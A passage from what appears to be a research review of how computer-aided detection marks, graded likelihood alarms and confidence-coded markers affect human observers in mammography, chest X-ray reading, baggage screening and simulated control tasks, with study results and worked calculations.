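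In the second experiment, the aid gave information about what an object was rather than where to look. Observers again looked at less of the image, but they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. Searching less of an image therefore doesn't always lead observers to miss more targets, perhaps because they skip places where a target is unlikely to be.

Radiologists also missed more unmarked lesions when the marks were poor in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments* (Zheng, Ganott and colleagues, 2001). Seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four kinds of marks, which covered either 90% or 50% of the lesions and added either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. Performance improved with the best marks and got worse as the marks became less accurate. The group later compared marking conditions for classifying masses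 as well, in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses under different computer-aided detection* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004).

This contradicts the reasoning from time and probability. A detector that marks only half the lesions leaves more of them in unmarked areas, so a rational reader would search those areas harder. One possible explanation is that false marks take up time and attention that the reader would otherwise spend elsewhere.

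Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, used the same four kinds of marks and 120 mammograms with 57 masses and 38 groups of microcalcifications. One radiologist looked for lesions only outside the marked regions. He found 76% of the lesions when there were no marks, and between 43% and 60% of the unmarked lesions when there were marks. His detection in unmarked areas got worse when the number of false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. The evidence is weak because only one radiologist took part, and part of the drop from 76% may have occurred because the unmarked lesions were harder to see.

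Whether marks help overall depends on how many targets the detector leaves unmarked. Let s be the share of targets it marks, h the observer's hit rate without marks, m the hit rate on marked targets and u the hit rate on unmarked ones. If marked and unmarked targets are equally difficult, the marks change the overall hit rate by

s(m − h) − (1 − s)(h − u)

If h is 0.76, u is 0.50 (within the range for Poller's reader) and m is assumed to be 0.90, a detector that marks 90% of the targets raises the hit rate by 10 percentage points. One that marks 50% lowers it by 6 points, and one that marks 65% leaves it unchanged. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would add to the harm from a poor detector.

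### Dismissing a target because it has no mark

An observer can also find an unmarked target and then decide that it is harmless. The best-known evidence is *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Twenty British film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the output of a commercial detector. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The software had marked 10 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and left 9 unmarked.

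The readers recalled so few of the women with missed cancers that the researchers ran a second study, in which 19 other readers judged the same mammograms without the software. The table gives the share of correct decisions, which means recall for a cancer and no recall for a normal case:

| Cases | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
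| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. When the researchers excluded these, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

The two groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the software, because the researchers could not assign readers at random. Readers without the software also did better on the cancers that the software marked correctly, where the marks should have helped the other group, though that difference was not statistically significant. These readers were also more willing to recall women, including healthy ones. For the cases with no marks, the average rates give a d′ of about 1.1 without the software and 0.7 with it, and a criterion of about 0.6 without it and 1.2 with it. So the readers with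 the software seem mainly to have required more evidence before recalling a woman whose mammograms had no marks. Less searching could produce a similar pattern, since a reader who skips an area misses any cancers in it and raises no false alarms there.

Alberdi and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. They also note that the software marked most normal cases, so the absence of marks was informative and it can be rational to find it reassuring. The readers had learned this in an earlier trial with the same software. In each set of 60 cases from that trial, one or two of the unmarked cases had cancer and 6 to 11 did not. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer. Nobody told the readers about the change, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Their reliance on the absence of marks may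 have suited the earlier sets but become harmful when the software missed cancers more often.

Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports a similar pattern from a study by Stephen Taplin and others, which used a different comparison. When the software left a visible lesion unmarked, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they worked without the software. Taplin thought that radiologists may have been deferring to the software over their own interpretation. Because the lesions were visible, the doctors seem more likely to have dismissed them than to have missed them through incomplete search.

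### Three radiologists who responded differently

Individual readers can differ a great deal. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes and then without them at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists these figures. Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place.

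The first two columns below show how many of the 12 findings without any box each radiologist got right. The last two cover all 24 findings that the boxes missed, calculated from each radiologist's overall sensitivity:

| | No box: with aid | No box: without aid | All 24 missed: with aid | All 24 missed: without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
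| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 11 |

Radiologist 2 lost nearly all the findings that the boxes missed, while the other two did slightly better with the aid than without it. Radiologist 2's overall sensitivity was still 81% with boxes and 79% without, because 16 extra findings on correctly boxed X-rays made up for 14 lost elsewhere. The same radiologist also deferred to false boxes, correctly judging 2 of 12 normal X-rays when a false box was shown and 7 of 12 when it was not.

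Being told the detector's miss rate did not protect this reader. Of the 60 X-rays with no box, 12 contained a finding, so the lack of a box was fairly weak reassurance. The session with boxes always came first, so the readers may have done better in the second session because they had practiced or remembered some images. That could explain part of Radiologist 2's loss, but the other two readers did not show the same pattern.

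On the correctly boxed X-rays, the radiologists' gaze reached the finding 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes. They also read for 4.9 seconds longer and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area. Coverage rose for all three radiologists, and Radiologist 2's median went from 47% to 53%. The main analysis left out X-rays whose finding had no box, so these measurements don't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched when the detector drew no box.

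### Do marks always harm the search elsewhere?

Marks do not always make people worse at finding unmarked targets. Radiologists 1 and 3 had no such loss, and neither did the observers in the second experiment by Drew and colleagues. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a 2025 mammography study by Gommers and others, in which radiologists with decision support looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the lesions, and were more accurate overall. The tissue they did not look at may have been mostly healthy.

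Other studies found no average effect. In one comparison of two commercial systems on digital mammograms, the average AUC was 0.71 without software and 0.72 with either system, and radiologists rarely changed their decisions. The trial that preceded the studies by Alberdi and colleagues, with 50 readers and 180 cases, also found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. But readers changed their recall decision for a given case about 28% of the time between reading with and without the software. When they had been unsure about a normal case, their decisions moved towards "no recall" with the software. The absence of marks may have correctly reassured them, to the benefit of healthy women.

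An average effect of zero can also result from gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the trial by reader ability and cancer difficulty in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones. The second estimate rests on very few readers and cancers, so its size is uncertain. Still, it suggests that skilled readers can lose the most sensitivity on difficult targets, because they would have found more of them unaided.

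Marks therefore seem to often, but not always, make observers worse at finding targets in unmarked areas. The effect is clearest when the detector misses many targets, when false marks are frequent, or when observers trust the aid more than its record justifies.

### Telling observers how the detector fails

The simplest remedy is a warning. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) asked non-radiologists to search mammograms with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants first read about either the aid's benefits or its drawbacks. The wording made no difference in the first experiment. In the second, a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced the harm that wrong marks caused. The result was similar in a third experiment, which had fewer cancers among the images.

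This suggests that a mild disclaimer does little, which fits the case of Radiologist 2, who knew the detector's nominal sensitivity. It doesn't show whether a strong warning would work on professionals or how long the effect would last. Warnings may also make observers distrust the aid and reject more correct marks.

A more specific warning might list the targets the detector tends to miss, such as small masses or vehicles under trees, so that the observer could search for them. No experiment seems to have compared such a warning with a general one in image search.

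### Lowering the threshold

The developer can reduce the number of unmarked targets by lowering the threshold. Suppose the detector in the 1,000-tile example then marks 95% of the targets and 20% of the other tiles. The expected number of unmarked targets falls from 1 to 0.5, and the number of marks rises from about 59 to about 208.

The analyst now has even less reason to search the unmarked area, where only about 1 tile in 1,600 holds a target. The extra false marks can also make search there worse, as Poller's reader and the seven radiologists in 2001 showed. But those experiments varied false marks separately from sensitivity, and lowering a threshold raises both. With higher sensitivity, fewer targets would depend on the analyst's own search, so the total number missed might still fall. The capsule endoscopy study used only one threshold, so it can't show whether this happens.

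Other displays avoid a sharp line between marked and unmarked areas. Shading the whole image can faintly highlight targets that the detector scored low, and showing marks only on request lets the observer search first. Later sections cover the evidence on both.

### Showing which areas the observer has inspected

A display could also track the observer's gaze and show which places remain unexamined. Krupinski and colleagues describe a related method that their group tested in 1990. Radiologists searched a chest X-ray while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The computer then circled the places where their gaze had rested for more than a second, and they looked again. Correct reports rose by 20% and false ones fell by 27% compared with a second look without circles.

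That display marked places the viewer had already looked at for a long time, whereas a coverage display would mark neglected ones. In a follow-up, circling likely tumour locations without using gaze data improved performance by a similar amount, 21%. The benefit may therefore have come from circling suspicious places rather than from feedback about the search.

The 1990 study also shows a limit of coverage displays. Radiologists had looked at about 65% of the missed tumours for a long time, on average 2.4 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for healthy areas. Telling them that they had examined these places would not have helped them recognise the tumours, and might have falsely reassured them.

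In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) ran six experiments that showed observers which parts of a display they had already looked at, and found no reliable improvement in search. The observers worked without a detector, so this feedback might still help people who neglect an area because a detector has left it unmarked. Nobody seems to have tested the feedback together with a detector.

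## Likelihood alarms: warnings in graded stages

A detector with a low threshold misses fewer targets but makes the cry-wolf effect more likely. Likelihood alarms are meant to ease this problem by keeping the low threshold and adding higher ones, so that weak evidence produces a mild warning and strong evidence an urgent one. Each stage therefore has its own positive predictive value.

### Splitting one alarm into stages

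Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood alarm displays*, proposed that a monitoring system should compute how likely an event is and show that likelihood in the alert. They tested one version that used colour and another that used the wording of a synthetic voice. Participants performed a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded alerts could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. But according to Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, only four people took part, and the graded alarm beat a two-state alarm only when the workload was high.

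Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, applied graded alarms to images. In a simulated subway checkpoint, 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. A message at the bottom of the screen showed a simulated detector's verdict. The binary alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning", for when the detector was less confident that it had found an item, and "Possible safe", for when it had found nothing but was unsure. The detector also drew a red rectangle around any item it found.

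The table shows the counts Zhou expected per 100 bags from a detector that is right 80% of the time. The last column gives the percentages recalculated for a checkpoint where only 1 bag in 100 holds a forbidden item and the detector's error rates stay the same.

| Message | Bags | Bags with an item | Share with an item | Share if 1 bag in 100 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: Danger | 38 | 24 | 63% | 4% |
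| Binary: Safe | 62 | 6 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Graded: Danger | 22 | 17 | 77% | 7% |
| Graded: Warning | 16 | 7 | 44% | 2% |
| Graded: Possible safe | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Graded: Safe | 42 | 2 | 5% | 0.1% |

The graded alarm flags the same 38 bags as the binary one, 24 with items and 14 false alarms. It only sorts them into 22 bags that probably contain an item and 16 that are slightly less likely than not to contain one. "Danger" is therefore right 63% of the time in the binary format and 77% in the graded one, which contradicts the description in Zhou's paper of "Danger" and "Safe" as conveying the same information in both. A participant who had just used the binary alarm could easily have underrated the graded "Danger".

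Grading the unflagged bags can help screeners find targets that the detector misses. Of the 6 items it misses, 4 are in the 20 "Possible safe" bags. A screener with time to re-examine 20 unflagged bags would find up to 4 items by choosing those, compared with about 2 by choosing at random from the 62 bags that the binary alarm labels "Safe". Most likelihood alarms in other experiments grade only the alerts and have a single "all clear", so they don't help screeners choose which unflagged bags to re-examine.

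At a prevalence of 1 in 100, even the graded alarm's "Danger" stage is wrong 93% of the time. The stages keep their order of likelihood, but none would be accurate enough to accept without looking at the picture.

### Obeying, ignoring and matching

If an operator cannot check an alarm, and a missed event and a needless response are equally bad, the operator makes the fewest mistakes by obeying every alarm when more than half are right and ignoring every alarm when fewer than half are. Manzey and colleagues call both policies extreme responding. Many people instead use probability matching, obeying about 80% of alarms if they believe that 80% are correct. When 80% are in fact correct, obeying every alarm is right 80% of the time, while obeying a random 80% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

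In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 8% of participants obeyed nearly all alarms when half of the alarms were correct, and 90% did when nine in ten were. Many more participants ignored nearly all alarms when fewer than 40% were correct. A likelihood alarm should therefore work by putting the most reliable alerts in a stage that people always obey and the doubtful ones in a stage that people can ignore at less risk.

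Wiczorek and Manzey compared a binary alarm system with a three-stage one, using 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did subtraction sums to order chemicals, and every eight seconds an alarm system judged whether a container of the finished product was faulty. They could click to repair the container or let it pass. Per 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, each system gave 68 alerts, about 29 of them correct. The binary system showed all 68 in red. The three-stage system showed 16 in red, 14 of them correct, and 52 in amber, about 15 of them correct.

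Participants with the binary alarm obeyed about 70% of the alerts. With three stages, they obeyed 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. The amber rate was close to the 29% accuracy of those alerts, as probability matching predicts. Participants accepted red alerts almost by reflex, including the false ones. The graded alarm therefore concentrated reflexive acceptance on the alerts that were usually right, without reducing it.

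Half the participants could also check a container's raw data, a pattern of marks that settled whether it was faulty, before deciding. Those with the binary alarm checked 92% of the alerts and obeyed 1% without checking. Those with the three-stage alarm checked 92% of the amber alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and obeyed the other 63% of the red ones without checking. With checking available, wrong decisions fell to a similarly low level with either alarm, but participants with the graded alarm got more done in the ordering task. Their checking rates work out at about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with about 63 for the binary alarm.

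### Three stages, four stages or a stricter alarm

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested whether four stages help more than three, with 44 students in the same simulated plant, without the option to check. The four-stage alarm kept the 16 red alerts and divided the other 52 into 18 amber ones, half of them correct, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of them correct.

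Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults, which Wiczorek and colleagues consider the more serious error for safety, did not differ significantly between the alarms.

The response counts help explain this. Participants had no evidence except the alert, so they could not tell true alerts from false ones within a stage. That makes it possible to estimate their errors from the number of alerts they answered:

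| Alarm | Alerts answered, of 68 | Needless repairs, estimated | Missed faults, estimated | Total errors, estimated | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 36 | 30 |
| Three-stage | 28 (16 red, 12 amber) | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23 | 18 |
| Four-stage | 29 (16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow) | 8.8 | 9.8 | 19 | 18 |

The last column gives the errors of someone who obeys each stage only if at least half its alerts are correct. With the binary alarm, this person would ignore every alert and miss all 30 faults, because answering all 68 alerts would produce 40 errors. With either three or four stages, this person would make 18 errors, the fewest possible. Participants therefore did better with the fourth stage because it brought them closer to this minimum, which it did not lower.

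Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that participants had answered most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones. They suspected that people had reduced the four stages to two, treating amber like red and yellow like green. If so, a binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work just as well.

*Do we really need more stages* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared a strict binary alarm with the lenient binary alarm, the three-stage alarm and the four-stage alarm. The study assigned each of 60 students to one of the four and analysed the data of 59. For every 100 containers, the strict alarm sounded 34 times and was correct about 69% of those times, but it missed about 7 of the 30 faults, before counting any human error. The lenient alarm missed one.

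People nevertheless missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, and their combined d′ was higher than with any other alarm. Everyone who used the strict alarm made exactly the same number of errors, apparently because they all followed it every time. Most users of the lenient alarm answered only some of the alerts, and they ignored more correct alerts than the lenient threshold had added. The four-stage alarm gave a higher d′ than the lenient binary alarm. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the three-stage alarm did not differ significantly from the lenient one. Of the 14 people who used the four-stage alarm, 10 ignored nearly all the yellow alerts, and about half answered nearly all the amber ones.

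These results suggest that the strict threshold accounted for most of the improvement. But the experiment favoured a strict alarm by penalising a missed fault and a needless repair equally. About 6 of the 34 yellow alerts are real faults and 28 are false alarms, so answering them all becomes worthwhile when a miss is penalised about five times as heavily as a needless repair. That ratio is plausible for a gun in a bag. The strict alarm misses those 6 faults, while the four-stage alarm still shows them. Zirk and colleagues add that developers could be held responsible for events their alarm failed to signal, and would probably refuse to build one that misses so many. They recommend four stages as a compromise.

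More than four stages seem to add little. *The more the better* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared alarms with three, four and five stages in 48 participants. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant. Zirk and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which people identified polygons as friends or foes. Alarms with four and eight stages improved performance over a binary alarm, but performance did not differ significantly among four, six and eight stages.

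The useful number of stages probably depends on how many responses the person can choose between. An operator who can only repair a container or leave it needs one cut-off, which a well-placed binary alarm provides. The participants who could also check the container usually matched the three stages to their three responses, repairing after red, checking after amber and doing nothing after green.

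### Experiments in which extra stages did not help

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no benefit from adding a third alert level. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, participants kept a cursor on target with a joystick while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An alert warned them when another aircraft was about to come within 3 miles. The binary alert turned the display's border red or spoke the word "conflict". The three-level alert added an amber border or the word "traffic" for cases that were hard to judge.

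Pilots did not detect conflicts more accurately or respond faster with the three-level alert. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% larger with it. In the second, the graded visual alert slowed their responses when tracking was difficult.

One reason may be that the third level did not separate correct alerts from false ones well. In the second experiment the binary alert was right in 42 of 58 cases (72%), and the top level of the graded alert in 30 of 42 (71%), so the pilots had no better reason to trust the top level than the binary alert. In Zhou's design, by contrast, splitting the binary "Danger" raised its accuracy from 63% to 77%. Wickens and Colcombe gave the middle level to every aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles, and Wiczorek and Manzey question whether an alert assigned by distance is a likelihood alarm at all. Colcombe's dissertation reported similar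 results from four experiments on the same kind of cockpit display, in which graded alerts did not make up for the harm that a lower threshold did to the pilots' other tasks.

Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots detected conflicts much more accurately with a lenient alarm than with a stricter one. This seems to contradict the result of Zirk and colleagues mostly because of how the alarms were labelled. The lenient cockpit alarm was right 72% of the time, slightly more often than the strict alarm in the plant, because half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. The pilots could also look at the traffic themselves.

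Graded stages seem to have done the most harm in Zhou's experiment. Each participant worked with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and viewed 100 images with the binary alarm and 100 with the graded one. At 70% and 80%, the two alarms did not differ significantly. At 90%, participants had a d′ of about 2.8 with the binary alarm and 1.87 with the graded one. The detector's own d′ was 2.56, so participants would have done better by copying its verdicts than they did with the graded alarm.

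Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages carry little information when the detector is nearly always right, and that they add stress and confusion. The counts support the point about information. "Warning" is right in 41% to 44% of cases at every level of reliability, and "Possible safe" hides an item in 20% to 22%. But these messages appear less often as reliability rises, for 64 of 100 bags when the detector is right 70% of the time and 16 of 100 when it is right 90% of the time.

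But confusion over those 16 bags can hardly explain the whole loss. Someone who obeyed the detector's "Danger" and "Safe" messages and flipped a coin for the other 16 bags would have a d′ of about 2.3. To fall to 1.87, participants must have done much worse than chance on the doubtful bags or overruled some "Danger" and "Safe" messages. Zhou's paper doesn't report results for individual messages, so it is unclear which happened.

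The finding also depends on six people in the 90% group. Each saw only 30 forbidden items per alarm type, so a few images change d′ a great deal. A participant who misses 2 items and wrongly reports 6 harmless bags has a d′ of about 2.9, while one who misses 6 and wrongly reports 10 has a d′ of about 1.9. One or two people who misunderstood the stages could have produced much of the gap. Zhou also excluded a participant for scoring below the detector, which can remove the people who use an alarm badly.

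Zhou concludes from these results that a less accurate detector should have a graded alarm and an accurate detector a binary one. The evidence for the first recommendation is weak. With the least accurate detector, the graded alarm received the highest trust ratings on several scales, but the differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, members of that group said they wanted more information from the system even if it slowed them down, and felt they had to check every "Safe" image. This explains why they liked the graded alarm, but they did not detect significantly more with it.

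### From control rooms to images

The experiments with the clearest results used no images, and an observer who searches a picture is in a different position from the operator of the simulated plant. When the plant's operators could not check a container, the alert was their only evidence. If a stage was right 44% of the time and they answered 44% of its alerts, they were choosing at random and were right about half the time. A baggage screener who reports 7 of the 16 "Warning" bags may have picked out exactly the 7 that contain an item. The same response rate can therefore mean blind matching in one setting and perfect judgment in the other. (How an observer should ideally weigh a cue against the picture is a matter for a later section.)

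The plant's checking option comes closer to image search, but anyone who checked a container learned the truth, while looking at an X-ray often leaves doubt. A screener may examine an image after a false "Warning", see an ambiguous shape and report it partly because of the message, as the inexperienced radiologists did with false boxes in the aneurysm study. The plant experiments therefore could not show this kind of bias.

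The other tasks differ too. In the plant, a graded alarm freed time for sums that earned the participant money. An image analyst would more likely spend the time on the next photograph or on the unmarked part of the same one. A dual-task experiment cannot measure whether the analyst would search that unmarked part.

Prevalence also limits how far these results transfer, as it does for binary marks. If only 1 container in 100 were faulty instead of 30, about 5% of the strict alarm's warnings would be correct instead of 69%, and about 14% of the graded alarms' red warnings. People might then start to ignore red as well.

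Evidence from search tasks is scarcer and weakly favours stages. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) asked people to find an unusually distorted shape among other "cells", as if making a medical diagnosis. They had either no aid, a binary aid that was right 84% of the time, or one of three graded aids that answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". All the aids had a d′ of 2. When the graded aids gave a verdict, they were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time, and those that answered "uncertain" more often were more accurate. With a target in half the displays, these figures imply that they gave a verdict on roughly 80%, 60% and 50% of displays. Every aid improved detection, and the graded ones showed only a trend towards a larger improvement.

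Swanson also reports an experiment by McCarley (2009) in simulated baggage screening. Participants were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one, but among graded aids with the same d′ they preferred the one that gave a definite answer more often. An aid that frequently labels cases uncertain is more accurate on the remaining cases, but people may find it less useful.

Image size also matters, because a likelihood alarm covers the whole image. If software raised the alarm whenever any part of an image scored above a threshold, a detector that wrongly marks 5% of empty tiles would set it off almost every time in the photograph of 1,000 tiles. Even if only 1 empty tile in 1,000 passed the threshold for the most serious stage, and the errors were independent, about 63% of photographs without a target would get the most serious warning. A graded alarm therefore suits a bag or a single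 X-ray better than a large aerial photograph, where grading each marked location separately is more useful.

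## Markers that show the detector's confidence at each location

With confidence-coded markers, the four boxes left in the second farm photograph at a threshold of 0.30 would no longer look alike. The truck in the open field, which scored 0.94, would stand out more than the hay bales, which scored 0.34.

Like graded alarms, markers coded by confidence could make a low threshold easier to tolerate, because the extra marks it produces look weak. Designers of automated target recognition favour low thresholds, as Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*.

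### Ways to put a score on a marker

Each code gives the observer something different to read, and each has its own way of misleading:

| Code | The shed, at 0.58 | What an observer can read | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Orange box on a scale from yellow to red | Which of a few classes the score belongs to | Two similar scores on either side of a class boundary look very different, and red suggests danger as well as confidence |
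| Saturation or lightness | Half-faded turquoise box | Roughly which of two marks scored higher | The same shade looks stronger on snow than on grass, and weak marks are easy to overlook |
| Size | Medium-sized asterisk | A rough ranking of the marks | A symbol twice as wide has four times the area, so differences look exaggerated |
| Line weight | Medium outline | Two or three levels | A thick outline may crowd a small, faint target |
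| Number | "58%" | The exact score | It looks like a probability even if the detector is badly calibrated, and 58 seems to differ from 61 |
| Word | "Possible" | A class, without a colour scale to learn | People attach different probabilities to the same word |

Size can show confidence for symbols but not for boxes, because a box's size already shows the extent of the object. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites a study in which people rated how intuitive different ways of depicting uncertainty were. Fuzziness ranked first, followed by location, lightness, arrangement, size and transparency. Few of these suit a detection box, because the target determines the box's location and a blurred or transparent outline is harder to see. Gardony and colleagues therefore left the box unchanged and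 put the confidence score above it, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. They chose the dots because earlier research found that people, especially those who are less comfortable with numbers, understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage.

Text and extra symbols clutter the picture. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes marking uncertain target identities on a military map with either a text label or a dot that gives details when the user points at it. In video, the confidence score can change many times a second, so a marker that shows it may flicker. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, reports the same problem with a fighter cockpit display and concludes that designers must slow the changes enough for people to follow.

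### Graded rings compared with plain rings

The psychologists who had tracked observers' eyes in visual noise later compared graded marks with binary ones in three experiments, published online in 2016. Observers with no professional training viewed displays of six patches arranged in a circle, each made of 200 coloured dots. The dots in a target patch tended towards red and those in the others, the distractors, towards blue-green, but the colours overlapped enough to make the patches ambiguous. Observers clicked on the patch that looked most like a target, then rated it on a six-step scale from "certainly a target" to "certainly not a target".

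A simulated detector had its own signal about each patch, independent of the dots' colour. The signal and the colour each had a d′ of 2.5. An observer who combined them perfectly would reach a d′ of about 3.5, so the detector could help even someone who judged the colours perfectly.

The detector's signal appeared in one of two formats. In the binary format, a grey ring surrounded every patch whose signal exceeded a threshold. These rings marked 90% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the graded format, all six patches had rings, ranging in colour from grey for an unlikely target to saturated turquoise for a likely one.

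The researchers simulated an observer before turning to human results. The program gave each patch two numbers, one for its visible colour and one for the detector's signal. With graded rings, it added the two. With binary rings, it first replaced the detector's number with 0 if it was below the threshold, or with the average for a target if it was above. It then found the patch with the largest total and responded "target" if that total exceeded a criterion.

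Suppose targets average 2.5 and distractors 0 on both scales, and the threshold is about 1.25. The invented figures below show how the binary format can change the choice:

| | Visible colour | Detector's signal | Total with graded rings | Total with binary rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Patch B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

With graded rings, the program chooses A, which has much more evidence in its favour. With binary rings, it chooses B because both patches have the same grey ring and B's dots are slightly redder.

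The researchers ran 10,000 simulated displays per condition at each of three signal strengths and varied the criterion to trace the curve of hits against false alarms. The graded curve was always above the binary one, which is unsurprising because the binary format discards information. The simulation assumes that people add the two kinds of evidence as the program does, which only an experiment could check.

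In the first experiment, 14 observers saw 150 displays in each condition, half of them with a target. The researchers excluded one other observer, who almost always reported a target. AUC was higher with graded rings than with binary ones, and it was also higher with graded rings and coloured dots together than with either alone, so observers used both. Graded rings did not slow them significantly.

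The second experiment gave weaker support for graded rings. Twelve observers searched displays with no aid, with graded rings, or with binary rings, and targets appeared in either 50% or 10% of the displays. The binary rings used either a lenient threshold, which marked 95% of targets and 20% of distractors, or a strict one, which marked 80% of targets and 5% of distractors. Observers did better with graded rings than with lenient binary rings, but the advantage over strict binary rings was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The two binary versions did not differ significantly from each other, and the pattern was similar at both prevalences. In every condition, observers missed more targets when targets were rare.

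The researchers inferred that the positive predictive value of a mark had little influence on how observers used it. They calculated that at 50% prevalence about 83% of the lenient marks and 94% of the strict ones were correct, but that calculation treats each display as a single patch. With six patches in a display, about 30% of the lenient marks and 59% of the strict ones would be correct at that prevalence, and only about 7% and 21% at 10% prevalence. The marks were therefore much less reliable than the published figures suggest, which makes the small effect of the threshold more striking. With 12 observers, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

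The third experiment asked where the advantage came from. Graded marks might help by showing which of several likely targets is best, or by letting observers rule out unlikely ones. Fifteen observers saw an asterisk beside each patch instead of a ring, with four versions:

- All asterisks stayed white, so there was no aid.
- Asterisks above the threshold turned blue and the rest stayed white.
- Every asterisk had a colour between black for an unlikely target and blue for a likely one.
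- Only asterisks above the threshold had a graded colour, and the rest stayed white.

The fully graded version gave the highest average AUC, followed by the version with graded colours above the threshold, the binary version and no aid. Both graded versions were significantly better than the binary one. The difference between the two graded versions, about 0.01 in AUC, was not significant, but the researchers estimated that it would have been with twice as many observers.

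This last result is the most useful for large images, because a designer can't put a ring around every tile of a satellite photograph but can easily colour the boxes that the detector already draws. If the finding holds, colouring those boxes gives most of the benefit.

The researchers called the effects modest. They did not expect graded marks to be a "magic bullet" that would make computer aids clearly valuable in clinics, and they thought the low positive predictive value of marks in screening was the larger problem. They added that a small gain can still matter when spread over thousands of patients.

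Two features of the task probably made the graded format look better than it would in practice. Real detectors examine the same pixels as the observer, so the two tend to make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perfect combination would give a d′ of about 2.9, instead of the 3.5 expected with independent errors. The six patches were also in plain view, so nobody had to search, and the experiments can't show whether coloured markers draw observers away from unmarked places more or less than plain ones do.

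### From larger symbols to percentages in mammography

Mammography software varied its marks by score long before these experiments. An early version circled marks with a higher probability of cancer, and Gilbert and colleagues describe a study of 120 cases in which readers were more likely to act on the circled marks. Their own study looked at a later version, whose asterisks and triangles were larger for higher scores. Other experimenters had concluded that radiologists would do better if they could use the software's estimated probability of cancer.

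Gilbert and colleagues compared recall decisions for women with small and large marks. For the women with cancer, the table counts only marks on the cancer itself:

| Women and type of mark | Recalled after a small mark | Recalled after a large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, mass | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Cancer, calcifications only | 11 of 14 (79%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| No cancer, mass | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
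| No cancer, calcifications only | 2 of 72 (3%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Readers recalled more women with large marks in every group except those with cancer and calcifications only, where the difference was not significant. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers may have recalled women with calcifications regardless of mark size, because calcifications are hard to judge as harmless.

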